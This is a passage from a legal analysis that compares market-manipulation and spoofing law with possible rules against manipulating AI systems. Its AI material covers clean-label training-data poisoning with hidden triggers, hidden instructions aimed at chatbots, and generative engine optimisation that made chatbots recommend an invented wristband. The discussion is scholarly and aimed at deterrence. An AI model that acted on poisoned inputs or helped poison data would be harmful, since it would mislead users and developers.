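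For AI inputs, the European approach would make it easier to act against the promoter, because nobody would have to prove why the fake articles were posted. But it would also burden the corrector, who would have to defend their pages if a company reported that the pages had produced an abnormal change in its chatbot's answers. Without proof of purpose, a fine is easier to justify than a prison sentence, and the EU divides its two instruments roughly along that line.

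### Real trades with a hidden purpose

Open-market manipulation means moving a price through real trades, without making a false statement. It is the closest match in existing law to clean-label poisoning, which uses correctly labelled samples. In both cases, only the purpose distinguishes the trades or samples from harmless ones.

US courts have long disagreed about whether a trader's purpose alone can make real trades unlawful. In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), prosecutors accused a trader of buying 75,000 shares to push a company's price up to $45. The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York, doubted that this purpose alone could be criminal, and reversed the conviction because the evidence of that purpose was too weak. In 2001 the Third Circuit, in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, required more than real trades, such as conduct that put inaccurate information into the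 market. The same year the D.C. Circuit held in *Markowski v. SEC* that real trades can be unlawful solely because of their purpose. A Texas judge took a narrower view in *United States v. Radley* (2009), dismissing charges that four BP traders had cornered the market in propane. The judge did not consider their bids misleading because the traders were willing to go through with them.

The most important recent decision is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025). Neil Phillips, who ran a British hedge fund, expected the South African rand to strengthen. In October 2017 his fund paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the price of a dollar fell below 12.50 rand at any time before 2 January. On 18 December the price fell to 12.52 rand and then rose.

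In the early hours of 26 December, when holidays had closed most markets, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars for rand. He said his "aim" was to "trade thru" 12.50, and he accepted whatever price buyers were bidding. In less than an hour he sold $725 million. When the rate reached 12.499, he told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price.

A New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud under Rule 180.1. He had told no lie, and each sale was a real exchange of currency at a price the other side accepted. The judge instructed the jury that a trade is manipulative if its purpose is to deceive others by sending a false price signal. It is not manipulative if the trader would have made it at the same time and in the same way for a legitimate reason, or if market participants are fully aware of the trade's terms and purposes.

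Phillips argued on appeal that he could be convicted only if deceiving the other side had been his sole purpose. He said he had also wanted to keep a stake in the rand's further rise once the option had paid out. The Second Circuit rejected the argument, saying that crimes of intent rarely require a single motive and that it knew of no commodities or securities fraud case that had required one. In some cases, it said, intent "is the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation". The court also held that prosecutors did not have to prove an artificial price under Rule 180.1, although they would have to prove one under the separate ban on price manipulation.

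Phillips was sentenced to time served, after a month in a Spanish prison, and a $1 million fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the appeal court's decision, though Lambert (2026), in *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*, describes this one as full support for that court. Courts elsewhere in the US remain free to disagree with the decision.

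*Wilson* and *Phillips* are more alike than their results suggest. In both, a trader used real orders to change a price that determined a payment under another contract. But DRW believed it was bidding less than the contract was worth, while Phillips took any price he could get and later complained that the fund would have to start getting rid of the rand. It is less clear whether DRW would win under Rule 180.1. DRW might not have bid so heavily in the 15-minute window without the other contracts, but its honest view of the price would be good evidence that it did not intend to deceive.

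Seven weeks before *Phillips*, the same appeal court had overturned the conviction of Mark Johnson, a bank's head of currency trading. A client had ordered about £2.25 billion at the 3 p.m. market rate. Johnson's desk bought £1.2 billion in the six minutes before 3 p.m., when the pound reached its highest price of the day. WilmerHale puts the bank's profit at about $7 million. Prosecutors had charged wire fraud, partly on the theory that Johnson had deprived the client of important information about the price. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of theory in another case, because the information was not property. The wire fraud statute protects money and property, whereas Rule 180.1 is directed at manipulation itself, so the choice of statute can matter as much as the trader's purpose.

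The instruction in *Phillips* would work well against someone who contributes correctly labelled samples containing a trigger. The attacker would not have contributed them in that form without the plan to make a model fail, and hides that plan from the people who rely on the data. A researcher who published the same samples with a clear warning would not be guilty, because users would know their purpose. Nor would the corrector, whose pages exist only to change a chatbot's answer but who does not intend to deceive anyone. The drawback is that nearly everything depends on evidence of intent, and few poisoners will state their aim in a recorded chat, as the defendant in *Phillips* did to a banker.

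### Enforcement before and after 2010

Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in 2010 that the agency had successfully prosecuted only one manipulation case in 35 years. That case was against Anthony DiPlacido, who had traded electricity futures. The count leaves out settlements, some of them large, such as BP's 2007 agreement to pay about $303 million over its traders' conduct in the propane market.

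Since 2013 the CFTC has brought dozens of spoofing cases, most of which ended in settlements. The largest was with JPMorgan, which agreed in 2020 to pay about $920 million. The main criminal trials over spoofing had mixed results at first, but later ones mostly ended in convictions.

| Year | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Michael Coscia | Convicted |
| 2018 | Andre Flotron, formerly of UBS | Acquitted |
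| 2019 | Jitesh Thakkar, a software developer | No verdict, and prosecutors dropped the case |
| 2020 | James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, formerly of Deutsche Bank | Both convicted |
| 2021 | Edward Bases and John Pacilio, formerly of Merrill Lynch | Both convicted |
| 2022 | Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak, Christopher Jordan and Jeffrey Ruffo, formerly of JPMorgan | Ruffo acquitted, the others convicted |

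Eight of the eleven defendants were convicted of at least one charge. Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) records that the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Chicago, upheld Coscia's conviction and three-year sentence.

The new definition explains only part of this. The figures compare different wrongs, since most cases before 2010 concerned price manipulation, which remains hard to prove, as *Wilson* showed. Trading had also become electronic, so exchanges kept a precise record of every order and cancellation, which investigators could search for patterns. Dodd-Frank gave whistleblowers a share of the penalties, and in 2018 the CFTC set up a task force on spoofing. Some traders pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues.

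Prosecutors also won several of the trials under older laws. The jury convicted Vorley and Chanu of wire fraud, not of breaking the spoofing ban. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former JPMorgan Traders’ Spoofing Convictions Affirmed on Appeal* (2025), Smith, Nowak and Jordan argued that spoofing distorts supply and demand but does not misrepresent the contract, so their counterparties got "exactly what they paid for". The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument and upheld their fraud convictions. Prosecutors could therefore have prosecuted much of this conduct without the ban, by treating an order that the trader does not want filled as a kind of lie.

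The ban probably helped most in the CFTC's civil cases, where the agency no longer had to show what the price would otherwise have been. But most of those cases settled, so courts have tested the definition in fewer cases than the agency has brought.

### Honest cancellation

Critics of the ban worry that it frightens traders who cancel orders for good reasons. In electronic markets, traders cancel most of the orders they place. A market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, replaces its orders whenever the market moves, so it places each order knowing that it will probably cancel it. An honest cancellation looks the same as a spoofer's in the exchange's records. A firm might therefore place fewer or smaller orders to avoid an investigation, which would make trading more expensive for everyone else.

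The main reply is that expecting to cancel an order is different from intending to cancel it. WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices* reports that an order is not spoofing if it was part of a legitimate, good-faith attempt to trade, and that recklessness is not enough. In *Coscia*, the Seventh Circuit made a similar distinction. An honest trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, such as a price change, while a spoofer never wants the order filled. When someone accepts a market maker's price, the market maker has made a trade it wanted.

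This reply is convincing as a defence at trial, but it is less help to a firm that has to explain a year of cancellations to investigators. Only data on how honest traders changed their behaviour after 2010 could show how large that burden is. Congress used the intent to cancel as a convenient sign of deception, but the literal text also covers some harmless conduct. A programmer who places a small order to check that the software can cancel it intends to cancel before execution, even though the order misleads nobody.

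One similar shortcut for AI inputs would be to ban publishing text meant for machines and not for people. The ban would cover an instruction hidden in white letters in an email, without any need to prove what the sender hoped to achieve. It would also cover the product data that shops add to their pages only for search engines, and the invisible picture descriptions that many websites carry for software that reads pages aloud to blind visitors. To leave these out, the offence would need a further element, such as an intent to mislead the system or its user.

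## Rules that forbid the act with little or no proof of intent

Some existing rules on number plates, road signs, product reviews and commercial publicity define a breach mainly by the act, as a ban on publishing text meant only for machines would. Most of them still require some proof of the accused's state of mind, but less than hacking or fraud law does.

| Rule | Act | State of mind | Maximum sanction |
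|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, section 320.061 | Attaching material that interferes with reading or recording a number plate | Knowledge | 60 days in jail and a $500 fine |
| Florida, section 320.262(2) | Buying or possessing a device made to obscure a plate | None stated | 60 days in jail and a $500 fine |
| England and Wales, Road Traffic Act 1988, section 22A | Interfering with a vehicle or traffic equipment, or putting something on a road | Intention to do the act, but the danger need only be obvious to a reasonable person | 7 years in prison |
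| US rule on fake reviews: writing or selling | Writing or selling a materially false review | None stated for a breach, but actual or implied knowledge for a penalty | Over $50,000 per violation |
| US rule on fake reviews: buying | Buying a materially false review of one's own business | The business knew or should have known, plus the same condition for a penalty | Over $50,000 per violation |
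| China, Anti-Unfair Competition Law, Article 9 | False or misleading commercial publicity | None stated, but a business can avoid a fine by proving that it was not at fault | 2 million yuan |

### Number plates that cameras cannot read

Automatic plate readers are image-recognition systems, so a coating that hides a plate from cameras but not from people is an everyday adversarial input. Whatever the driver's reason, Florida's section 320.061 forbids attaching a coating, covering or "other material" on or around a plate if it interferes with the plate's legibility or with "the ability to record any feature or detail".

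Florida lawmakers added a mental element to the state's ban on altering license plates when they brought back the possibility of jail. *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes* (Marsey, 2025), a lawyer's guide for police chiefs, explains that a breach was a crime until October 2010 and then became a minor traffic infraction. At the start of 2025, the ban applied to anyone who "violates this section" (FindLaw, *Unlawful to alter motor vehicle registration certificates, license plates, temporary license plates*, 2025). *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (Florida Legislature, 2025) made a breach a crime again from 1 October 2025, but only for a person who "knowingly violates" the section. A separate traffic law still requires every plate to be legible at 100 feet, whatever the driver knows.

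The same Act created section 320.262, on devices that hide, switch or obscure plates. Under the Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025), a person commits an offence by buying or possessing one, with no state of mind specified. The offence refers to purpose only in defining the device, which must be "designed or adapted" for hiding or obscuring a plate. A prosecutor can prove that by examining the device, without proving what its owner intended. Using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest is a felony.

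The new law caused confusion over decorative plate frames. Marsey notes that many cars, if not most, have one, often because the dealer fitted it without the buyer's consent. The City of Weston warned residents that even a dealer's frame could be illegal if it covered any part of the plate. Kerner (2025), the head of the state's motor vehicle department, read the law more narrowly in *Obscured License Plates*, telling police on 12 December that a frame was lawful if it left the number and registration decal visible and an officer could still identify the state.

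Two days later, police in the town of Davie arrested Demarquize Dawson, who spent the night in jail. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *South Florida police department apologizes to man for 'invalid' arrest*, the officer's affidavit described dark tint over the plate, but WDBO reports that the arrest was over the frame on his rental car. The police department apologised, called the arrest invalid and blamed the law's wording. Kerner's memo does not fully resolve the problem, because it interprets section 320.262, which protects a plate's "primary features", while section 320.061 protects "any feature or detail".

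Most arrests seem to have been for clearer breaches. WIOD's *Florida Officials Clarify New License Plate Obscuring Law* (2025) found that arrest reports typically concerned plates that were fully covered or too dark to identify. But a broad offence also affects people who are never prosecuted for it. In Local 10's *Confusion over new Florida license plate law leads to mistaken arrest in Davie* (2025), the law professor Tamara Lave says the law lets police "stop just about anybody". Marsey describes three earlier cases in which officers stopped a driver over an obscured plate and then found evidence of another crime. In two of them, the courts ruled that the frame was lawful and excluded the evidence. In the third, a judge estimated that more than half of Florida's vehicles had frames.

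Other states have tried to limit such laws. California's ban on driving with a product that obscures a plate from an electronic reader doesn't mention purpose, but its ban on altering a plate's reflective coating covers only people who do so to keep law enforcement from reading the plate. Texas lists exceptions for harmless obstructions such as trailer hitches and wheelchair lifts. A list works for number plates because few ordinary objects block them, but nobody could list all the harmless reasons for publishing a page that changes a chatbot's answer.

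### Stickers on road signs

Bans on tampering with road signs come closer to defining the offence by conduct alone. California forbids anyone without lawful authority to attach any material to an official traffic sign. A prosecutor does not have to show that the material misled a driver or a car, or that anyone meant it to. Putting a sticker on a stop sign to make a competitor's cars crash probably falls outside the two main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it breaks the California rule. The rule also covers a teenager who puts a band's name on the sign. That breadth is acceptable because only the highway authority has a good reason to change a stop sign.

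In January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, concluded in a joint report on automated vehicles that existing offences already covered much of the interference such vehicles might suffer. The most useful in England and Wales is section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988. It applies to anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, interferes with a vehicle or traffic equipment or puts something on or over a road, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The accused must mean to do the act but need not intend the danger, or even notice it.

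A sticker that makes a car misread a sign is a harder case, because a reasonable passer-by might see no danger in it. Section 22A partly solves this by requiring courts to consider what the accused is shown to have known, as well as what they should have known. An engineer who had tested the sticker on a car's software could therefore be guilty, while someone who put up the same sticker as decoration might not be. The prosecution would have to prove what the engineer knew, but not the engineer's motive.

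The Commissions recommended making clear that the separate offence of tampering with a vehicle covers an automated vehicle's sensors and software. They also recommended a more serious offence for wrongful interference that causes death or serious injury.

### The presumption that crimes require a guilty mind

When a criminal statute does not mention a state of mind, courts often require one anyway. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), prosecutors had charged Harold Staples with possessing an unregistered machine gun, an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. Someone had altered his rifle so it could fire automatically. Staples said it had never done so for him and that he did not know it could. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the US Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun. It reasoned that Americans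 have long owned guns lawfully, and that Congress was unlikely to have meant to impose such a harsh sentence on people who did not know the facts.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied a similar presumption in *B v DPP* (2000). The case concerned a sexual offence against children under 14, and the statute did not say what the accused had to know about the child's age. The judges held that the prosecution had to prove that the accused did not honestly believe the child was 14 or over. Only express words or a "necessary implication" in the statute could remove that requirement.

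Courts more readily set the presumption aside and accept strict liability for offences with light penalties, and for "public welfare" offences concerning things such as food, medicines and explosives, because people who deal in such things should expect strict regulation. Legislatures can also override the presumption. In *Chicone v. State* (1996), Florida's Supreme Court required guilty knowledge for the offence of possessing illegal drugs, but the state's legislature partly reversed that decision in 2002. Florida courts might read knowledge into the offence of possessing an obscuring device, as *Chicone* did for drugs, which would protect someone who bought a used car without noticing the plate-flipper fitted to it.

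Courts would probably give the same treatment to a strict criminal offence of changing an AI system's output. Publishing is ordinary and mostly lawful, so a court would be reluctant to imprison someone who did not know a chatbot would read their page. But the presumption usually protects only people who are mistaken or ignorant about the facts, so the shopkeeper who knows that a chatbot copies the shop's page every day would still be guilty.

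### Fake reviews and what a business should have known

The presumption applies to crimes, so a legislature can avoid much of it by using civil penalties. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, used civil penalties in its rule on fake reviews and testimonials, which took effect on 21 October 2024.

The rule forbids a business from writing, creating or selling a consumer review that materially misrepresents that the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. This part mentions no state of mind, which makes sense because a business that invents a customer almost certainly knows it has done so. A business that buys reviews of its own products breaks the rule only if it "knew or should have known" that they were false in one of these ways. This standard is close to ordinary carelessness and lower than negligence in the *Model Penal Code*.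 The buyer's liability does not extend to a business that only hosts reviews or that invites its customers in general to write them.

To obtain a civil penalty in court under the FTC Act, the FTC must also show that the business had actual knowledge, or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", that its act was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. This is unusual, because a mistake about what the law forbids is not normally a defence, even in a criminal case. The knowledge is not hard to prove when a business has invented customers, since a court can infer it from what any reasonable business would realise.

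The FTC could already act against deceptive reviews under its general powers, but it usually could not obtain a penalty for a first offence. Its rule on fake reviews allows such penalties. Whether a chatbot is involved makes little difference, because a business that sells invented customer reviews breaks the rule whether shoppers read them directly, a chatbot summarises them or nobody sees them.

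The rule covers only some of what a promoter might publish. An article by an invented journalist is not a consumer review, although the FTC could challenge it as an ordinary deceptive practice. A separate part of the rule forbids a business to present a review website it controls as independent, which would cover some of the ranking sites marketers build for chatbots to find.

### The wristband that did not exist

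China's experience with generative engine optimisation is the best evidence so far of what happens when regulators apply conduct-based rules to AI inputs. The state broadcaster brought the practice to national attention in its annual consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026. Its English-language channel, CGTN (2026), reported that companies were paying providers to make almost any product appear prominently in chatbots' answers.

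The broadcaster had asked an industry insider to invent a smart wristband for a demonstration, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". China Media Project reports that the insider used Liqing, a GEO program sold openly online, to produce and distribute reviews by fictitious consumers and experts. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband, and three days later several platforms were. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the insider's side had posted little more than a dozen articles.

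Alibaba responded that such methods did not affect the core reasoning of its model, Qwen. That may well be true, but the methods do not depend on changing a model. A researcher quoted by the World Internet Conference compared them to contaminating the materials an AI consults rather than rewriting its brain. Hacking law fits the case poorly for the same reason.

China had no rules specifically about GEO at the time of the broadcast, according to Cheng. Regulators relied mainly on existing advertising and competition laws. Song Xiangqing, of a Chinese association for commercial economics, called for legislation against deliberately polluting AI data sources, which would have made intent part of the offence.

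### Chinese enforcement since the broadcast

The first changes came from companies and trade bodies. Some chatbots began to label commercial content more clearly. In April, over 40 organisations published an initiative on responsible GEO, and in June a newspaper's research institute published a "red book" describing nine kinds of risk. 范 (2026), in *影响AI答案的红线在哪？*, explains that the book separates conduct that calls for caution from conduct businesses should avoid. The technical standards are voluntary too. 证券时报's *GEO服务告别“无标可依” 行业首份团体标准公布* announced the first industry standard for GEO services. Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, lists manipulation among the subjects China's standards cover, along with contracts, pricing and how to measure a brand's visibility in AI answers.

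The national internet regulator began its yearly campaign against AI misuse around the end of April. 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a newspaper investigation, reports that the campaign made "AI data poisoning" a priority. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) notes that companies can have their services suspended and, in serious cases, be referred to the police.

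Two local regulators have each fined a GEO firm 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). In a case announced in June, a firm in Beijing's Chaoyang district had posted an invented score of 99.6, market share of 49% and renewal rate of 99% on its own website. In October, the Shenzhen regulator announced a fine for a firm that had tested chatbots to learn which kinds of content they favoured, made up industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false publicity under Article 9 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and a related rule on online competition.

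The OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) describes a Hangzhou judgment against two companies whose AI writing tools produced fake recommendations for a social media platform. The court found unfair competition, ordered the companies to stop and awarded 100,000 yuan in damages.

The Beijing and Shenzhen regulators seem to have had different views of what made the conduct unlawful. The Beijing regulator said the invented figures had disrupted the normal operation of AI search products. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026), a commentary by two competition-law scholars, distinguishes this theory from false publicity and explains what each requires.

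To prove false publicity, a regulator must show that a business spread false or misleading commercial information. It does not necessarily have to prove that a chatbot used the information or that any customer believed it. Whether chatbots repeated the claim mainly affects how serious the case is and how large the fine is.

A regulator that alleges technical interference must also prove that the business used technical means to obstruct or damage the service. 陈 and 朱 argue that a false citation by a chatbot does not necessarily amount to interference in the legal sense. That makes the Beijing regulator's reasoning look doubtful, although a Chinese court treated distorted air samples as damage to a monitoring system in Guiding Case 104. 陈 and 朱 also warn against relying on a single answer, because a chatbot may recommend a product in one conversation and not in the next. They suggest repeating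 tests over time and recording what the firm posted and where.

Neither theory obviously covers posts that are each accurate but misleading together. 陈 and 朱 say that regulators should not presume a breach merely because a business often repeats true information, or because a chatbot then recommends it. They accept that selective facts could still mislead overall, but leave that to be judged on the evidence in each case.

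Chinese advertising law can fill part of this gap because it requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements. A business that disguises a paid article as independent journalism may break that rule even if the article is accurate. Scholars and practitioners disagree about how much weight to give this. A former prosecutor told 北京青年报 that the only test of whether content is "poison" is whether it contains untrue information. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes four tests: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. An accurate but disguised article passes the prosecutor's test but fails Ge's transparency test.

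The fines have probably not deterred many people. Each was about 50,000 yuan, which Caixin Global reports is roughly what listed companies pay per quarter for services that shape what chatbots tell investors about their earnings. 北京青年报 found in June that the trade was continuing under milder names, such as "source management", and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it.

### Easier cases and their cost

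Under the false-publicity rule, a regulator can build most of its case from the published page. An investigator in Shenzhen had to show that the ratings were invented and that the firm had posted them. Unlike the American prosecutors in *Phillips*, the investigator did not have to find a recorded conversation about the firm's aims, and did not have to trace a particular answer to a particular article. The rule also applies whether or not the manipulation succeeds, which suits AI inputs because luck partly determines which pages a chatbot picks up.

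The question of fault is harder to avoid when a regulator pursues the client who ordered the articles. 陈 and 朱 would place the main responsibility on a client who directs others to invent data, or knowingly lets them continue. Brands often say they did not know what their contractors were doing, but a lawyer quoted by the World Internet Conference thinks this excuse carries little weight with regulators. Under China's general law on administrative penalties, a business escapes a penalty if it has enough evidence to prove that it was not at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. The FTC's "should have known" standard leads to a similar result, but the agency must prove the carelessness.

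The Apollo-9 broadcast shows how such a rule could catch harmless or useful acts. The broadcaster's side invented a wristband, published false reviews of it and got chatbots to recommend it, as the GEO firms do for products. If the law banned feeding false information to AI systems regardless of intent, the journalists would have broken it to expose the trade. Thomas Germain of the BBC would also have broken it with his invented record for eating hot dogs. China's competition law avoids this problem without a test of motive, because it regulates what businesses say to promote goods and services, and the broadcaster was not selling wristbands. The FTC's rule likewise applies only to businesses.

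That limit matters for political speech too. China Media Project notes that Chinese officials and state media use "AI poisoning" to describe ideological threats as well as fake products, and that real harm to consumers can help justify restrictions that go too far. A ban on "polluting" AI data that was not confined to commerce could cover people who publish facts or opinions that the authorities dislike. If officials decided what counted as pollution, it could also cover true corrections.

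Because of the same limits, these rules do not cover the most dangerous manipulator, an attacker who adds correctly labelled samples containing a hidden trigger to a public data set. That attacker is not advertising anything, inventing a customer or altering a road sign. A conduct-based rule could cover the attacker by forbidding undisclosed triggers in shared training data, much as California forbids material on stop signs. But an illustrator who alters pictures before posting them online might also break that rule, unless it applied only to data sets whose operators had clearly said what contributors may add.

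## How courts prove intent, including when software acts

An offence that depends on purpose is useful only if prosecutors can prove the purpose. People rarely admit their purpose, so courts let juries infer it from other evidence. Jurors can consider how the accused designed a tool, the patterns its use left in records, and what the accused wrote, searched for, stood to gain or tried to hide. They also consider whether any innocent explanation fits the facts.

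### The rules in Coscia's program

In the 2015 spoofing trial of Michael Coscia, the rules of the computer program that placed his orders were evidence of his intent. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeal court's opinion upholding his conviction, describes a round of trading in copper futures. The program offered to sell five contracts at slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at rising prices, which made demand look strong, and someone bought the five contracts. The program then bid for five contracts at a lower price while offering to sell 184. Once it had bought the five, it cancelled the large orders.

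The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

Prosecutors had to show that he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Their best witness was Jeremiah Park, who had designed the software for him. Park testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy" and to "pump [the] market". He also explained that the program cancelled the large orders in any of three situations:

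- A set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds.
- Another trader had accepted part of a large order.
- Other traders had completely filled the small order.

An honest trader might well use the first rule. The second is much harder to explain, because it cancels an order just as the order starts to be filled.

Coscia offered an innocent explanation. He said he had noticed that people traded more when one side of the market was larger than the other, and that his orders were real and anyone could accept them. When CFTC lawyers asked why only the large orders had rules to avoid being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that the rules reduced his risk, which he had thought was common sense. His large orders sometimes exposed him to as much as $50 million, so the concern was plausible. But a trader worried about that risk could have placed smaller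 orders.

### What the trading records added

The exchanges' records allowed prosecutors to compare Coscia's large orders with his own small ones and with other people's trading.

| Measure | Coscia's figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
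| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Coscia's order-to-trade ratio, the average size of his orders divided by the average size of the resulting trades, was about 16.

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing measurable separated him from the rest. He was right that a high cancellation rate proves little, but the contrast between his small and large orders was much more informative. A compliance director from the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate, whereas Coscia's small orders were about 100 times as likely to be filled as his large ones. The appeal court accepted that no single piece of evidence proved his intent, but held that a jury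 could easily find it from all of it together.

### Why the court found the offence clear enough

Coscia also argued that the spoofing ban was unconstitutionally vague. Congress had put the word "spoofing" in quotation marks, as if traders already agreed on its meaning, but Coscia said they did not. The CFTC had not defined the word in a regulation.

The court answered that the statute defines spoofing in the brackets that follow the word, so nobody needed a definition from the industry or the agency. It also held that Coscia could not rely on the difficulties a hypothetical honest trader might face, because the statute plainly covered his own conduct. Finally, the intent requirement limited prosecutors to charging people they believed had meant to cancel their orders from the start.

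A ban on "manipulating" a chatbot would be open to the same complaint of vagueness, and requiring a defined purpose would help to answer it. But the purpose must be specific. An intent to cancel an order is a fairly plain fact about what someone planned, whereas an intent to "influence an AI system improperly" would still leave open what counts as improper.

### The acquittal of Andre Flotron

In April 2018 a jury in New Haven, Connecticut, acquitted Andre Flotron, a former precious-metals trader at the Swiss bank UBS. Bloomberg's *Ex-UBS Metals Trader Flotron Beats Spoofing Conspiracy Case* (2018) calls the verdict the first acquittal in a spoofing-related case since the 2010 ban. The trial lasted six days and the jury deliberated for four hours, according to *GT Secures Spoofing Acquittal in Flotron* by Greenberg Traurig, the law firm that defended him.

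Legal experts quoted in Law360's *Ex-Trader's Acquittal Shines Spotlight On Evidence Of Intent* (2018) thought the acquittal showed how risky it is to prosecute spoofing without more direct evidence of intent. In Coscia's trial, the man who carried out his instructions had described them to the jury. Cancelled orders alone are weaker evidence, because jurors must consider why a trader might have changed their mind.

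The acquittal does not clearly test that point, however. Rubin (2018), in *Ex-UBS Metals Trader Acquitted in Spoofing Case*, reports that a judge had already thrown out six other charges, including spoofing itself, so the jury considered only a charge of conspiracy to commit commodities fraud. Conspiracy requires an agreement, and jurors could have believed that Flotron spoofed the market but doubted that he had agreed with colleagues to do it. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so their reason is unknown.

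### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

The case against Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, the brothers acquitted of charges involving $25 million in cryptocurrency, tested other kinds of evidence. It concerned Ethereum, a blockchain on which computers called validators take turns adding blocks of transactions. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialist builders assemble the blocks. An intermediary called a relay passes each block to the validator, but reveals its contents only after the validator has signed a summary of the block.

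The brothers targeted automated trading programs known as sandwich bots. When such a bot detects a large pending purchase, it buys first, then sells at a profit after the purchase pushes up the price. In *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, Chowdhary (2026) explains that the brothers placed eight bait transactions in April 2023. The bots spent about $25 million on rarely traded tokens to profit from the expected price rise.

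One of the brothers' validators was due to add the block. It signed a summary with two important fields set to zero, and the relay, which did not check those fields, released the block's contents. The brothers then replaced their purchases with sales. The exchange took about 12 seconds and left the brothers with the bots' money and the bots with tokens that were hard to sell.

Prosecutors alleged plenty of evidence that the brothers acted on purpose. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, they planned for months and studied how their victims traded. They set up shell companies, moved the money through a series of transactions to hide where it came from, and refused requests to return it. They also searched online for ways to carry out the plan and hide their part in it, for exchanges with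 weak identity checks, for lawyers, for extradition procedures, and for the crimes with which they were later charged.

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Someone may look up a crime because they fear they are committing it or want to check that they are not. Competing traders also have lawful reasons to study each other and hide their strategies. The searches for exchanges with weak identity checks are harder to explain innocently, because they suggest the brothers expected to have to hide the money.

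### A "wrongful" purpose

The main dispute over the mental element was whether the brothers had to know that their conduct was illegal. DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared* reports that prosecutors wanted the judge to tell jurors they could convict even if the brothers did not know this. The defence called the proposal "outrageous" and said the law required proof that the brothers had acted knowingly, wilfully and with intent.

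Judge Jessica Clarke partly agreed with the prosecution. She told the jury that the defendants did not need to know they were breaking the law, which follows the usual rule that ignorance of the law is no defence. She also told them that "wrongful means a bad purpose", which left jurors to decide what a bad purpose was in a market where the victims' own bots made money at other traders' expense.

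Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the judge declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because the jury could not agree on a verdict after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation. In their last note, the jurors wrote that some of them had cried and many had not slept. One juror later told a prosecutor that they could not agree on how to apply the law, according to ForkLog's *US Court Dismisses Case Against MEV Bot Attackers*, whose headline incorrectly describes the mistrial as a dismissal.

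Within days, prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February, as Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reported. The brothers asked the judge to acquit them instead. At a hearing described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, their lawyer argued that the bait transactions included no promise about the order of trades, and that MEV-Boost had no terms of service. When Judge Clarke asked whether Ethereum's penalty for an invalid signature operated like a rule, the lawyer answered that it was only a "disincentive". The prosecution pointed to specifications stating that MEV-Boost was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks, and to a patch that its makers issued within 24 hours.

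On 16 November 2026 Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and she found that the false fields, which the software never read, "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

Prosecutors are very unlikely to get another chance at a conviction if a judge acquits the defendants after a jury deadlocks. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional rule against trying someone twice for the same crime barred the government from appealing such an acquittal.

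The wire fraud charges would have failed even with conclusive proof of a bad purpose, because another element was missing. Morrison Foerster's *Material Misrepresentations in Wire Fraud Prosecutions* draws a similar lesson from *Connolly*, the LIBOR case. A poisoner who put a false author's name on a document might have the same defence if neither the developer's software nor any person ever read the name.

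### Evidence of intent in a poisoning case

No court appears to have decided a criminal case about training data poisoned with a hidden trigger. But investigators could look for the same kinds of evidence as in the trading cases.

| Kind of evidence | What investigators might find | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
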